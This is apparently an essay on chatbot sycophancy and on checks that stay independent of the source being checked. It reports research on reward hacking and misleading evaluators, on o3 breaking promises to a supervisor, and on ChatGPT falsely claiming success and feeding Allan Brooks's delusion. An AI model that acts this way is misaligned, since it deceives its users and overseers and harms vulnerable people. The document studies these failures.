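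Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared a sycophantic adviser with one that disapproved of the user's actions. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel from the Reddit forum and read one reply. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how people who received the sycophantic advice differed from those who received the disapproving advice.

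| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral reply | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Half of those with the sycophantic adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the others.

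Yet people rated the sycophantic adviser's replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the adviser more, and were more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust the reply less, but the reply influenced them just as much.

The advice has already changed the judgement that participants rely on when they give these ratings. A woman who becomes more certain that she was right about a quarrel has more reason to think well of an adviser that told her so. Participants who imagined a Reddit quarrel could have checked the advice against the forum's vote if the experimenters had shown them the vote, but they didn't.

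The experiments leave some questions open. In the third one, no outside group had judged the quarrels, so some participants may have been in the right. It also had no neutral adviser for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. The disapproving adviser may therefore account for some of the difference, by making people doubt themselves or by annoying them. Except for the letters, the experiments measured only what people said they would do about the quarrel.

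### Approval without correctness

People can reasonably disagree about who was right in a quarrel. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions with known answers to test whether training on approval makes a model more accurate or only more convincing.

In one experiment, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with a reward model that imitated human judgements. They then gave people three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training increased people's approval by 6 percentage points but barely improved the answers. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 65% of the time, up from 41%. Their overall error rate rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

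In another experiment, the model wrote computer programs, and students had ten minutes to check each one. The students mostly relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest. Approval rose by 14 points, again with hardly any gain in correctness. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. In the reading experiment, the model sometimes invented evidence for wrong answers. Nobody had designed the training in either experiment to produce misleading answers. The models were much smaller than today's and the evaluators had little time, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current systems.

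Automatic graders now do much of the judging in training, for example by checking whether a program works. Flattery doesn't affect these graders, but a model may still learn to pursue high scores instead of what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of training, before any safety training.

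Good grades can't reveal this problem, because if the grader rewards honesty, a model that follows its developers' wishes will be honest, and so will one that acts only to get a high grade. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool during a task it could finish only by using that tool.

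| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed what it had learned about the grader much more closely than the early one did. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the grader and other authorities disagreed only about trivial matters, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. The trend was weak or uncertain on some types of task. These versions of o3 were never released to the public, so the results don't show how often a released model would behave this way. They do show that a model can earn good grades for honesty and still not be honest when the grader rewards something else.

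### Whether approval is the main cause

Many researchers have blamed sycophancy mostly on training with human preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They used three measures of sycophancy, and preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

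The bigger change often came earlier, when the models learned to imitate example answers. One of the three measures, ELEPHANT, records how often a model's advice validates users, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing of a problem. Scores rose from 41–53% before this stage to 75–84% after it. Preference training then changed them by at most 4 points. It even made two of the models less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than users' preferences.

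This is good evidence that approval isn't the only cause, but it doesn't rule it out as one. The three models learned from fixed collections of compared answers, whereas OpenAI had used clicks from its users. Approval may also have shaped the example answers. OpenAI says that humans or existing models write its examples, and an existing model may already have learned to please people. Yang and colleagues didn't test where the sycophancy in the examples came from.

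Sycophancy could also arise from the way users check answers. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a company wants its chatbot to look reliable and users check answers more often when the answers surprise them. Suppose users check 50% of surprising answers and 5% of the rest. A wrong answer is then ten times as likely to be caught if it is surprising. The company therefore has a reason to make its chatbot agree with users, even if they would be equally happy with a surprising answer.

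### How sycophantic current models are

Current models still often give way to users, at least in conversations designed to test them. In September 2026, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, in *FIGS*, tested eight widely used models in 390 conversations with a simulated user who pushed for a particular answer over five messages. Grok 4.6 behaved sycophantically in 26% of the conversations, GPT-6 Astra in 27% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64%. About a third of the failures were serious. Nearly all of them came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. These percentages don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately selected difficult conversations.

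An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced the sycophancy rate to 3% for GPT-6 Astra and 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the replies often became cold. In separate conversations that tested how well the models responded to people's feelings, Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42%. An instruction that also asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared reduced Gemini's sycophancy only to 25%, but didn't make its replies colder. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned this instruction to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also ask developers not to train models on their test, because a model could learn to score well with the automatic judge without becoming less sycophantic.

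Developers report progress on their own tests. Anthropic, for example, said that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower on sycophancy than the earlier Claude Opus 4.1. But Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no clear change across the industry. They told 102 models from 17 companies which way a user was leaning on each of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Every model offered more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Since 2024, newer models have been neither significantly better nor worse in this respect.

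How sycophantic a model appears depends on what the test counts as sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites a comparison in which two tests ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures whether a model gives in on factual questions, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on one test while users still find it just as flattering.

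Conlon and Schwardmann also ran an experiment with 1,500 people, and its results are more reassuring than those of Cheng and colleagues. Participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, then discussed it with an ordinary chatbot, with a more sycophantic one, or not at all. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it, but it still brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Most of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. With the more sycophantic chatbot, people's choices ended up about as far apart as with no discussion.

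Participants may have expected the chatbot to favour their side and allowed for it, while still learning from its facts and counterarguments. People may find this harder in their own quarrels, where most of the chatbot's information comes from them. How a sycophantic chatbot affects beliefs over a long conversation is a separate question.

People also rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This fits with Cheng and colleagues' results if people prefer moderate agreement to either disapproval or gushing praise. In that case, training on approval may stop making chatbots more sycophantic once they reach the level that users like best. But users would still be giving high ratings to a chatbot that favours their side, so developers would not learn from those ratings that anything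 was wrong.

### The case for listening to users

User feedback is still useful to developers. Users can tell when a program won't run, a link leads nowhere or a reply is rude, and they find faults that no developer thought to test for. OpenAI wrote in its account of the failed update that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If users click thumbs-down on 10% of answers with a fault they can see and 1% of other answers, a click has a likelihood ratio of 10, which makes it strong evidence of a visible fault. But they would click it on only 1% of answers with a flattering mistake they don't notice, the same rate as for good answers.

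Developers can use such complaints without treating them as a score. The chapter on hallucinations (false statements by a model) in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 has a section on how the model performs in cases that users had flagged. Someone can check a flagged answer against the facts, so the complaint only has to identify which answer to check. Many users also helped expose the problem with the GPT-4o update by complaining that it flattered them. Those complaints were more informative than an average of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

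Ignoring users would also be paternalistic, because developers have no special authority to decide how much encouragement an adult should receive before a job interview. Users are the best judges of whether a reply was clear or comforting, just as the mourner was the best judge of her poem. The cold replies in Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment were a fault that a developer measuring only accuracy would have missed.

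But people who ask whether they were wrong in a quarrel usually want to know the answer. Yang and colleagues describe a part of the ELEPHANT test that gives a model the same quarrel twice, told once by each person involved. The model counts as sycophantic if it tells both of them that they did nothing wrong. Each person might be pleased with that verdict, but would probably be less pleased after learning that the other had received it too.

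## Conversations that return the user's belief as evidence

Sycophancy can create a self-confirming loop within a single conversation, without further training. A user mentions what she suspects, the chatbot replies with points that fit her suspicion, and she counts them as fresh evidence. She then states the suspicion more firmly, and the next reply fits the firmer version. The woman whose sister had turned cold might ask a chatbot why and suggest envy. If the chatbot lists five signs of envy, she will probably recognise two or three. If she had suggested overwork instead, it could have listed five signs of overwork, and she would have recognised some of those too.

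### Learning from one's own guess

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what such replies would do to someone who reasons perfectly. She has seen some data, *d*₀, and gives each hypothesis *h* a probability *p*(*h* | *d*₀). She picks one hypothesis, *h*\*, with those probabilities, and tells the chatbot about it. An impartial chatbot would ignore her guess and reply with an example from the world. A sycophantic one draws its example, *d*₁, from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples she would expect to see if her guess were right. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs in the usual way:

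*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

Batista and Griffiths prove that the result, averaged over all the guesses she might make and all the examples she might receive, equals *p*(*h* | *d*₀), the belief she started with.

Imagine 100 users who each think explanation A is 60% likely and explanation B 40% likely. Sixty of them suggest A to the chatbot and 40 suggest B. Examples that point to A make up 80% of all examples if A is true and 20% if B is true. The chatbot chooses examples as if the user's suggestion were true, so it gives an example pointing to A to 48 of the 60 users who suggested A and to 8 of the 40 who suggested B. These 56 users become 86% confident in A. The other 44 receive an example pointing to B, and their confidence in A falls to 27%. Average confidence in A is still 60%.

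This calculation doesn't depend on which explanation is true. If the conversations continue, the average will stay at 60% while each user drifts towards certainty, until about 60 of them are almost sure of A and 40 are almost sure of B. An impartial chatbot would have brought nearly all of them to the true explanation.

By the averaging rule from the fuel gauge example, the average stays at 60% as long as results arrive at the rates people expect. A real test can bring a group closer to the truth because its results don't follow those rates. But the sycophantic chatbot in the example showed users evidence for A 56% of the time, as often as they expected.

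The user in this analysis has no confirmation bias and would have accepted evidence against her guess. Her only mistake is assuming that the chatbot's examples are independent of what she told it.

### A rule about three numbers

To test this on people, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers going up" would propose 8-10-12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was just "numbers going up", so 1-2-3 would also have fitted, and few people tried a set like that. Proposing examples that fit a guess is often a sensible way to search, especially for something rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because every example that fits the guess will also fit the rule.

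In the new version, a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 supplied the numbers, and the rule was that all three must be even. Each of 557 participants began with 2-4-6, typed a guess at the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. They then repeated this with new numbers, for three rounds in total. The chatbot's instructions were randomly chosen from five sets.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Participants who found the rule |
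|---|---|
| Show random sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Show sets that contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Show sets that fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Run the game, with no advice on choosing numbers | 5.9% |

The last row shows the default chatbot, whose users did about as badly as those whose chatbot had instructions to confirm their guesses. Their confidence also rose by an average of 5.4 points between the first round and the third. Confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot, fell by 20.6 with the contradicting one, and fell by 56.8 among people who saw random numbers, the group that was most often right.

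The numbers the chatbot showed were genuine examples of the rule, but they misled people because of how it had chosen them. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12. If the real rule allowed any even numbers up to 20 and the chatbot picked at random, only 8 sets in 1,000 would go up by two, whereas all of them would if her guess were right. The likelihood ratio would be 125, so the set would be strong evidence for her guess. But a chatbot that looks for sets to fit her guess will show her 8-10-12 under either rule, so the ratio is 1 and the set is no evidence for her guess.

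Random numbers also worked better than numbers chosen to contradict the participant, perhaps because a contradiction removes only one guess at a time. The set 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "going up in equal steps". A random set can also conflict with ideas the participant hasn't thought of yet.

The gap between random numbers and the default chatbot is too large to be luck, but some of the other differences could be. For instance, two groups with the same underlying rate could easily produce results of 14.1% and 8.4%. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed. But even if a sixth of the random group left and none of them would have found the rule, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

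The puzzle took about five minutes and nobody cared about the answer. People hold beliefs about politics or their families more firmly, so a few examples might move them less, although chatbots may also be less likely to contradict them on those subjects. The experiment also doesn't show why the default chatbot chose the examples it did. Training on approval may be the reason, or the model may have interpreted a guess as a request for examples of it. Tone seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples, since people did no worse with the chatbot that praised them than with the default one.

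### How true statements can support a false belief

Two new examples made people a little overconfident about a number puzzle. In 2025, newspapers began reporting on people who had become certain of something absurd after talking with a chatbot for weeks. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) ask whether this could also happen to a perfect reasoner.

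In one of their illustrations, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe (they are) and starts out 50% sure. In each round she tells the chatbot that they are safe or that they are dangerous. If she is 60% sure that they are dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts, such as the day's headlines, and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood. A user who thinks the chatbot picked its fact at random will give the fact a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.

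One reply therefore moves her from 50% to 60%. Replies for opposite sides cancel out. Once she has received twelve more replies for one side than for the other, her odds have changed by a factor of 1.5¹², or about 130, and she is more than 99% sure. Chandra and colleagues count a user as having spiralled if she becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. With an impartial chatbot, this happens less than 1% of the time, when the facts happen to favour the falsehood.

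A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user has just said, and invents a fact if neither of the two real ones supports it. If it does this in every round, the real facts no longer affect what the user comes to believe. The user's first statement is as likely to be false as true, and the reply strengthens the user's belief in it either way, so half of all users spiral into a false belief.

A chatbot limited to true statements can still do this by choosing which truth to mention. The chance that both facts favour vaccine safety is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so in the other 64% of rounds at least one fact, such as a headline about a child's severe allergic reaction to a flu shot, favours the falsehood. If the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, the falsehood gains a net 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 replies per round on average, and she will be 99% sure of it after about 43 rounds. With an impartial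 chatbot, the truth would have gained a net 0.20 replies per round. A chatbot with ten such facts to choose from could support the falsehood in 99% of rounds.

Most users in the model don't keep saying the same thing. When they lean towards the truth, the chatbot supports that too, and it can do so in 84% of rounds. The pulls towards truth and falsehood balance when a user is about 71% sure of the falsehood. A user who starts undecided and by chance receives three more replies for the falsehood than for the truth will be 77% sure of the falsehood, and from there the conversation will, on average, move her further from the truth.

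Chandra and colleagues varied the share of replies that were sycophantic and ran 10,000 simulated conversations for each setting. They also simulated users who had been warned. These users knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but had to work out from the conversation how often theirs was being sycophantic.

| User | Chatbot that invents facts | Chatbot limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
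| Unaware of sycophancy | Spirals become more common as sycophancy rises, reaching 50% of users | Fewer spirals, but clearly more than with an impartial chatbot even if only 10% of replies are sycophantic |
| Warned | About 1% or less, and highest at moderate rates of sycophancy | About 1%, and rising with sycophancy |

A chatbot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, misled some unaware users, but fewer than a sycophantic one did. Warned users became suspicious of a chatbot that nearly always agreed with them, and went back to being undecided. Limiting a sycophantic chatbot to selecting true facts helped unaware users, but it made the sycophancy harder for warned users to detect, because its replies looked more like those of an impartial chatbot.

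Chandra and colleagues conclude that warnings would reduce spirals without eliminating them. But no source could eliminate them, because someone who is justifiably 99% sure will still be wrong about one time in a hundred. Averaged over all the rates of sycophancy that the warned user considers possible, her chance of spiralling can't exceed about 1%, so in this model the warning works about as well as one could hope. The greater worry is that real users don't respond to warnings the way the model's user does. Chandra and colleagues mention Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe and continued to spiral even after he suspected his chatbot of sycophancy.

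The model's most important omission is every other source of information, such as doctors and headlines the chatbot didn't choose. Suppose the user keeps saying that vaccines are dangerous, but also sees one fact per round that the chatbot didn't choose. The falsehood was gaining 0.28 replies per round, and the outside fact offsets 0.20 of that, so she would need about 150 rounds to spiral instead of 43. With two outside facts per round, she would move towards the truth.

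The model also treats each reply as a separate piece of evidence, although a real chatbot often rephrases a point it has already made. It covers only belief, whereas people in the reported cases also stopped sleeping and withdrew from their families. The simulations show that perfect reasoning is not enough to protect someone who relies only on a sycophantic source. They can't predict how many people will spiral, because the 60%, the two facts and the 100 rounds are arbitrary.

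### Allan Brooks's discovery

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived outside Toronto, did have other sources. He had no history of mental illness. He later gave his whole conversation with ChatGPT to the *New York Times*, whose account appears in DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds dates and some details.

On 6 May 2025, Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He had used the chatbot for years, for recipes and for advice during his divorce, and recalled, "I always felt like it was right". When he said that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Around midnight he asked whether he sounded delusional, and it replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". When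 he objected that he hadn't finished high school, it replied that Leonardo da Vinci had no formal education either.

Over the following days they developed a theory, which ChatGPT named "chronoarithmics", in which numbers change over time. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to use the theory to break the encryption that protects payments and passwords. When these made little progress, it reported success anyway. This could have been a good test, since a program either breaks a code or doesn't, but Brooks couldn't read the programs and learned the result only from ChatGPT.

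On 15 May, at ChatGPT's urging, Brooks began warning security agencies and cryptographers that their codes were no longer safe. Almost nobody answered. ChatGPT told him that people were silent because the findings were so serious, and two days later it told him that a security agency was probably watching him. When his brother said that he seemed manic and had delusions of grandeur, ChatGPT wrote a long message explaining why his brother thought so and why his brother was wrong. Like the Azande, who drew on shared beliefs, Brooks had an explanation for each failure, but his came from the source whose reliability was in question.

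Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times. It reassured him every time, and would have done so whether or not the theory was sound, so its reassurances were not evidence for the theory. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on more than 200 of the messages. According to Milton, the tools flagged 86% of ChatGPT's messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and 91% for flattering him as unique.

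Brooks's friends were little help, because he sent them screenshots and several became excited too. He also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, which answered that if the theory worked, he would be an almost unprecedented genius. That was true but didn't help him judge whether the theory worked, and he took it as encouragement.

On 24 May he tried again. By then ChatGPT had claimed to decode a signal from deep space, and dozens of astronomers had ignored his messages about it. He realised that his earlier questions to Gemini had been leading, so he opened a new chat, described the theory as hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was right at "approaching 0%". For half an hour he passed each chatbot's arguments to the other, until ChatGPT wrote that the discovery was false. He had spent about 300 hours on the conversation.

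When the *Times* gave Gemini and Anthropic's Claude excerpts from the conversation and had them write the next reply, both went along with the delusion much as ChatGPT had, whatever point they started from. So Gemini's answer on 24 May isn't good evidence that it was a better chatbot. Brooks hadn't shown it the weeks of enthusiasm that led up to the claim, and he had stopped indicating which answer he hoped for. Those two changes made Gemini a more independent check, but not a fully independent one, since different chatbots can share the same faults.

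The case only partly fits Chandra and colleagues' model. Brooks received plenty of outside evidence, such as his brother's alarm and the experts' silence. In the model, this evidence would have counted in full, but ChatGPT interpreted it for him. ChatGPT had also long been making false claims, not just selecting true facts.

### How many cases, and what causes them

There is no good estimate of how many people have had such an experience. The Human Line Project, a support and campaigning group that Brooks later joined, had documented almost 300 cases by late 2025, and press reports had linked 14 deaths to serious cases, according to Chandra and colleagues. These are cases that people chose to report or that journalists happened to find, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

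Hospital records make it possible to count cases among a known number of patients. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises a study by Zachary Bergson and colleagues of 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of these patients, about one in 7,700, as having psychosis linked to their chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having used it. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, an earlier version of the study, explains that the researchers searched patients' records for words such as "ChatGPT" and that three raters then read the notes.

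The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only patients who had sought care and whose clinicians had recorded their use of AI. It would have missed someone like Brooks, who saw a therapist afterward and was told he was not mentally ill.

In 64% of the 28 cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms. In 21%, the delusion was about the chatbot itself. The chatbot rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. But 61% of these patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those whose delusions concerned AI they hadn't used. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages of psychosis are having strange experiences and are "hungry for answers". A chatbot that builds on their first explanation gives them the answers they want.

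Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Bergson and colleagues link this to the model's sycophancy. The timing is weak evidence for that link, since many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians may have become more willing to ask about them. The study also covers only one medical centre, and nobody has validated its system for rating cases.

Psychiatrists disagree about how much of this to blame on chatbots. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma of the University of California, San Francisco prefers the term "AI-associated psychosis", because heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. Sarma compares it to the many showers a patient with bipolar disorder takes at the start of a manic episode, which don't cause the mania. A chatbot may instead hasten or worsen an episode that someone would have had anyway. Sarma thinks a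 chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in a person with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, the head of psychiatry at the University of Michigan similarly says that psychosis often begins when something such as a strong drug or a bereavement affects a person who was already vulnerable, and that a chatbot might be another such trigger.

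A vulnerability can be invisible until something exposes it, so a clean medical history doesn't rule one out. Clinicians disagreed even about Brooks. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of his conversation, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. His own therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan described the chatbot as an accelerant that turned a spark into a fire, which is compatible with both views of what started it.

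Sarma also describes a loop without delusion or flattery. A patient who worries about her health tells ChatGPT about an ache, and it replies that this sounds normal and lists the symptoms that would call for a doctor. She asks the same question 20 times a day. Each answer is appropriate, but the relief it brings may lead her to ask again, and a human adviser would have noticed the pattern.

Chatbots often reinforce delusions that users already have. Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reports that an analysis of such users' conversations found this frequently. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, Grok and Gemini encouraged an invented user with symptoms of psychosis, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT tried to de-escalate. But Elaine Shen and colleagues, in a study that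 Psychiatric News covered in March 2026, found that every version of ChatGPT they tested gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages at a rate they considered clinically unacceptable.

Milton reports that OpenAI says it has cut ChatGPT's improper replies to users in distress by 65 to 80%. Adler has warned, in a passage quoted by Santa Clara University, that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. Eight US state attorneys general also sued the company on 14 October 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT had encouraged delusions, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

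### Models that learn from their own users

That loop ended when Brooks closed the chat. A slower one may connect many users' conversations. A chatbot influences what people write, developers train its successor partly on that writing, and the successor returns those ideas to its users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench beliefs, including false ones, across a population. They call a belief *locked in* when it has become dominant and contrary evidence can hardly change it.

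In their mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the chatbot what they currently believe. The chatbot combines these beliefs and broadcasts the result. Users treat the result as independent information, although it includes their own earlier opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The chatbot then learns from their revised opinions and broadcasts the evidence again.

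Whether the evidence keeps gaining weight depends on how much weight the chatbot and its users give each other's opinions. Suppose the chatbot multiplies the weight of each user's opinion by λ₁, and each user multiplies the weight of the chatbot's by λ₂. With *n* users, a piece of evidence that goes to the chatbot and back to all of them returns with *n*λ₁λ₂ times its original weight. If that product is 0.9, the evidence counts once, then 0.9 times, then 0.81 times, and so on, for a total of 10 times its original weight. People become overconfident, but new measurements eventually outweigh the repeated evidence, and they reach the truth. If the product is 1.1, the evidence gains weight on every trip. After 50 trips, it returns with 117 times its original weight, and new measurements can never outweigh it.

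Qiu and colleagues prove that when the product is above 1, the group's estimates will not converge on the truth. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if each side gives the other slightly more than a tenth of full weight. But they note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

Under the theorem, the final estimate will be wrong, but not necessarily by much. The estimate depends mostly on the earliest measurements, and if 100 people make independent errors, even their first few measurements will average out close to the truth. The danger is much greater if everyone begins with the same mistake, which the model excludes by assuming that errors are independent. The model also leaves out people who check facts for themselves and chatbot abilities that come from something other than human opinion.

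Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in words, using 100 copies of a small language model to play people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on questions such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and reported back. After 200 rounds, the group had converged near one end of the range of opinion on all four topics. No new evidence entered these discussions, and language models playing people may defer to an authority more readily than real people do.

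Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models for about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If models learn from users and then influence them, variety should start to fall faster when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

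On their main measure, it did so after all three replacements they could study. Over the year, ideas in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, while those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active users individually, the estimated effect of a new version was negative on all six of their measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

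This is suggestive at best. A new version may attract different people or suit different tasks, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas in people's messages also doesn't show that their beliefs have changed or are false. And even if new models do make users' messages more alike, the loop also requires that the models learned those ideas from people whom earlier versions had influenced, which the WildChat data can't show.

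A randomised experiment could properly measure the first half of the loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users and not others, much as Piccardi and colleagues rearranged feeds on X. Testing the whole loop would be harder, because it would also require training new models on what each group later wrote. AI companies are best placed to do that, since they have both the conversations and the models.

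## What makes a check independent

Testing the whole loop between chatbots and their users would require an AI company's data, but most checks on a source are much smaller. They still have to provide evidence that the source's guidance can't influence and that could contradict the source, as a dipstick does when used to check a fuel gauge. People must also decide what would count as failure before they know the result.

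The need to choose a measure before seeing the results is easy to overlook. Suppose admirers of a career adviser can judge her by her clients' pay, hours, promotions, health or enjoyment of work. Each of these improves 80% of the time if she is good and 20% of the time if she is useless, independently of the others. If her admirers choose one measure in advance and it improves, the likelihood ratio is 4. If they wait for the results and pick any measure that improved, a good adviser will almost always pass, but a useless one will pass 67% of the time, and the ratio falls to about 1.5. Azande questioners had a similar freedom when they decided, after a contradictory answer, that the poison had been bad.

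### Matching the check to the route

Which check a person needs depends on what the guidance may have changed.

| What the guidance may have changed | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Withhold the guidance from some people, or let chance decide what they receive | OkCupid's false match percentages, or forecasts that nobody reads |
| The user's judgement | Record the judgement before showing the guidance | A house buyer writes down her estimate, then looks up the online valuation |
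| The cases people see | Include cases that the source did not choose | A music service plays some songs at random |
| The next version of the source | Measure an outcome that nobody's approval decides | Developers compare a chatbot's answers with known facts |

Blocking one way that a source can shape the evidence may leave another open. Suppose an employer hires only applicants whom a piece of software recommends, and a manager who never sees the software's scores finds that 80% of them do well. The scores can't have swayed her. But if 80% of the rejected applicants would also have done well, the software is useless, and she can't tell this from her ratings. To find out, the employer would have to hire some rejected applicants at random and have her rate them too.

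A model can learn to pass whatever test its developers train it on without improving much otherwise, as Wen and colleagues' model did with two simple tests of its programs. Developers therefore need to judge a model by tests they didn't train it on.

### Who was typing

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder of a person who cannot speak while that person points to letters on a board or keyboard. Its best-known advocates, Douglas Biklen and Rosemary Crossley, believed it revealed unexpected literacy in autistic people. *Perspective*, an article defending the method, explains that helpers were originally meant to withdraw their support as soon as they could, so that people would learn to communicate independently.

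In facilitated communication, a helper who was unknowingly choosing the letters would have seen fluent sentences whether or not the client could read. But helpers sincerely felt that they were only steadying the client's hand, so each fluent sentence seemed to prove that the client could write. If a helper who was choosing the letters had asked the client whether the method worked, she would have unknowingly written the answer herself.

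In 1991, staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took up the method, and 25 autistic people there were soon typing with helpers. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues then ran an experiment, published in 1993, expecting to find at least some evidence that the messages were genuine. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an article on a website critical of the method, describes the experiment in detail. The researchers chose 12 clients who could reliably type at least single words with help, nine of whom regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The study's nine helpers firmly believed in the method.

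All 12 clients typed their consent to the study with their helpers. Since the helpers might have written those answers themselves, the researchers also got permission from parents, guardians or a committee.

The clients looked at pictures of everyday objects and typed what they saw. In some trials, nobody touched the clients. In others, a helper supported the client's arm and saw either no picture, the same picture as the client, or a different one. The table shows what the typed answers should have named if the client was choosing the letters, and if the helper was.

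| What the pair saw | If the client was writing | If the helper was writing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the client saw a picture | The client's picture | A guess, or nonsense |
| Both saw the same picture | That picture | That picture |
| Each saw a different picture | The client's picture | The helper's picture |

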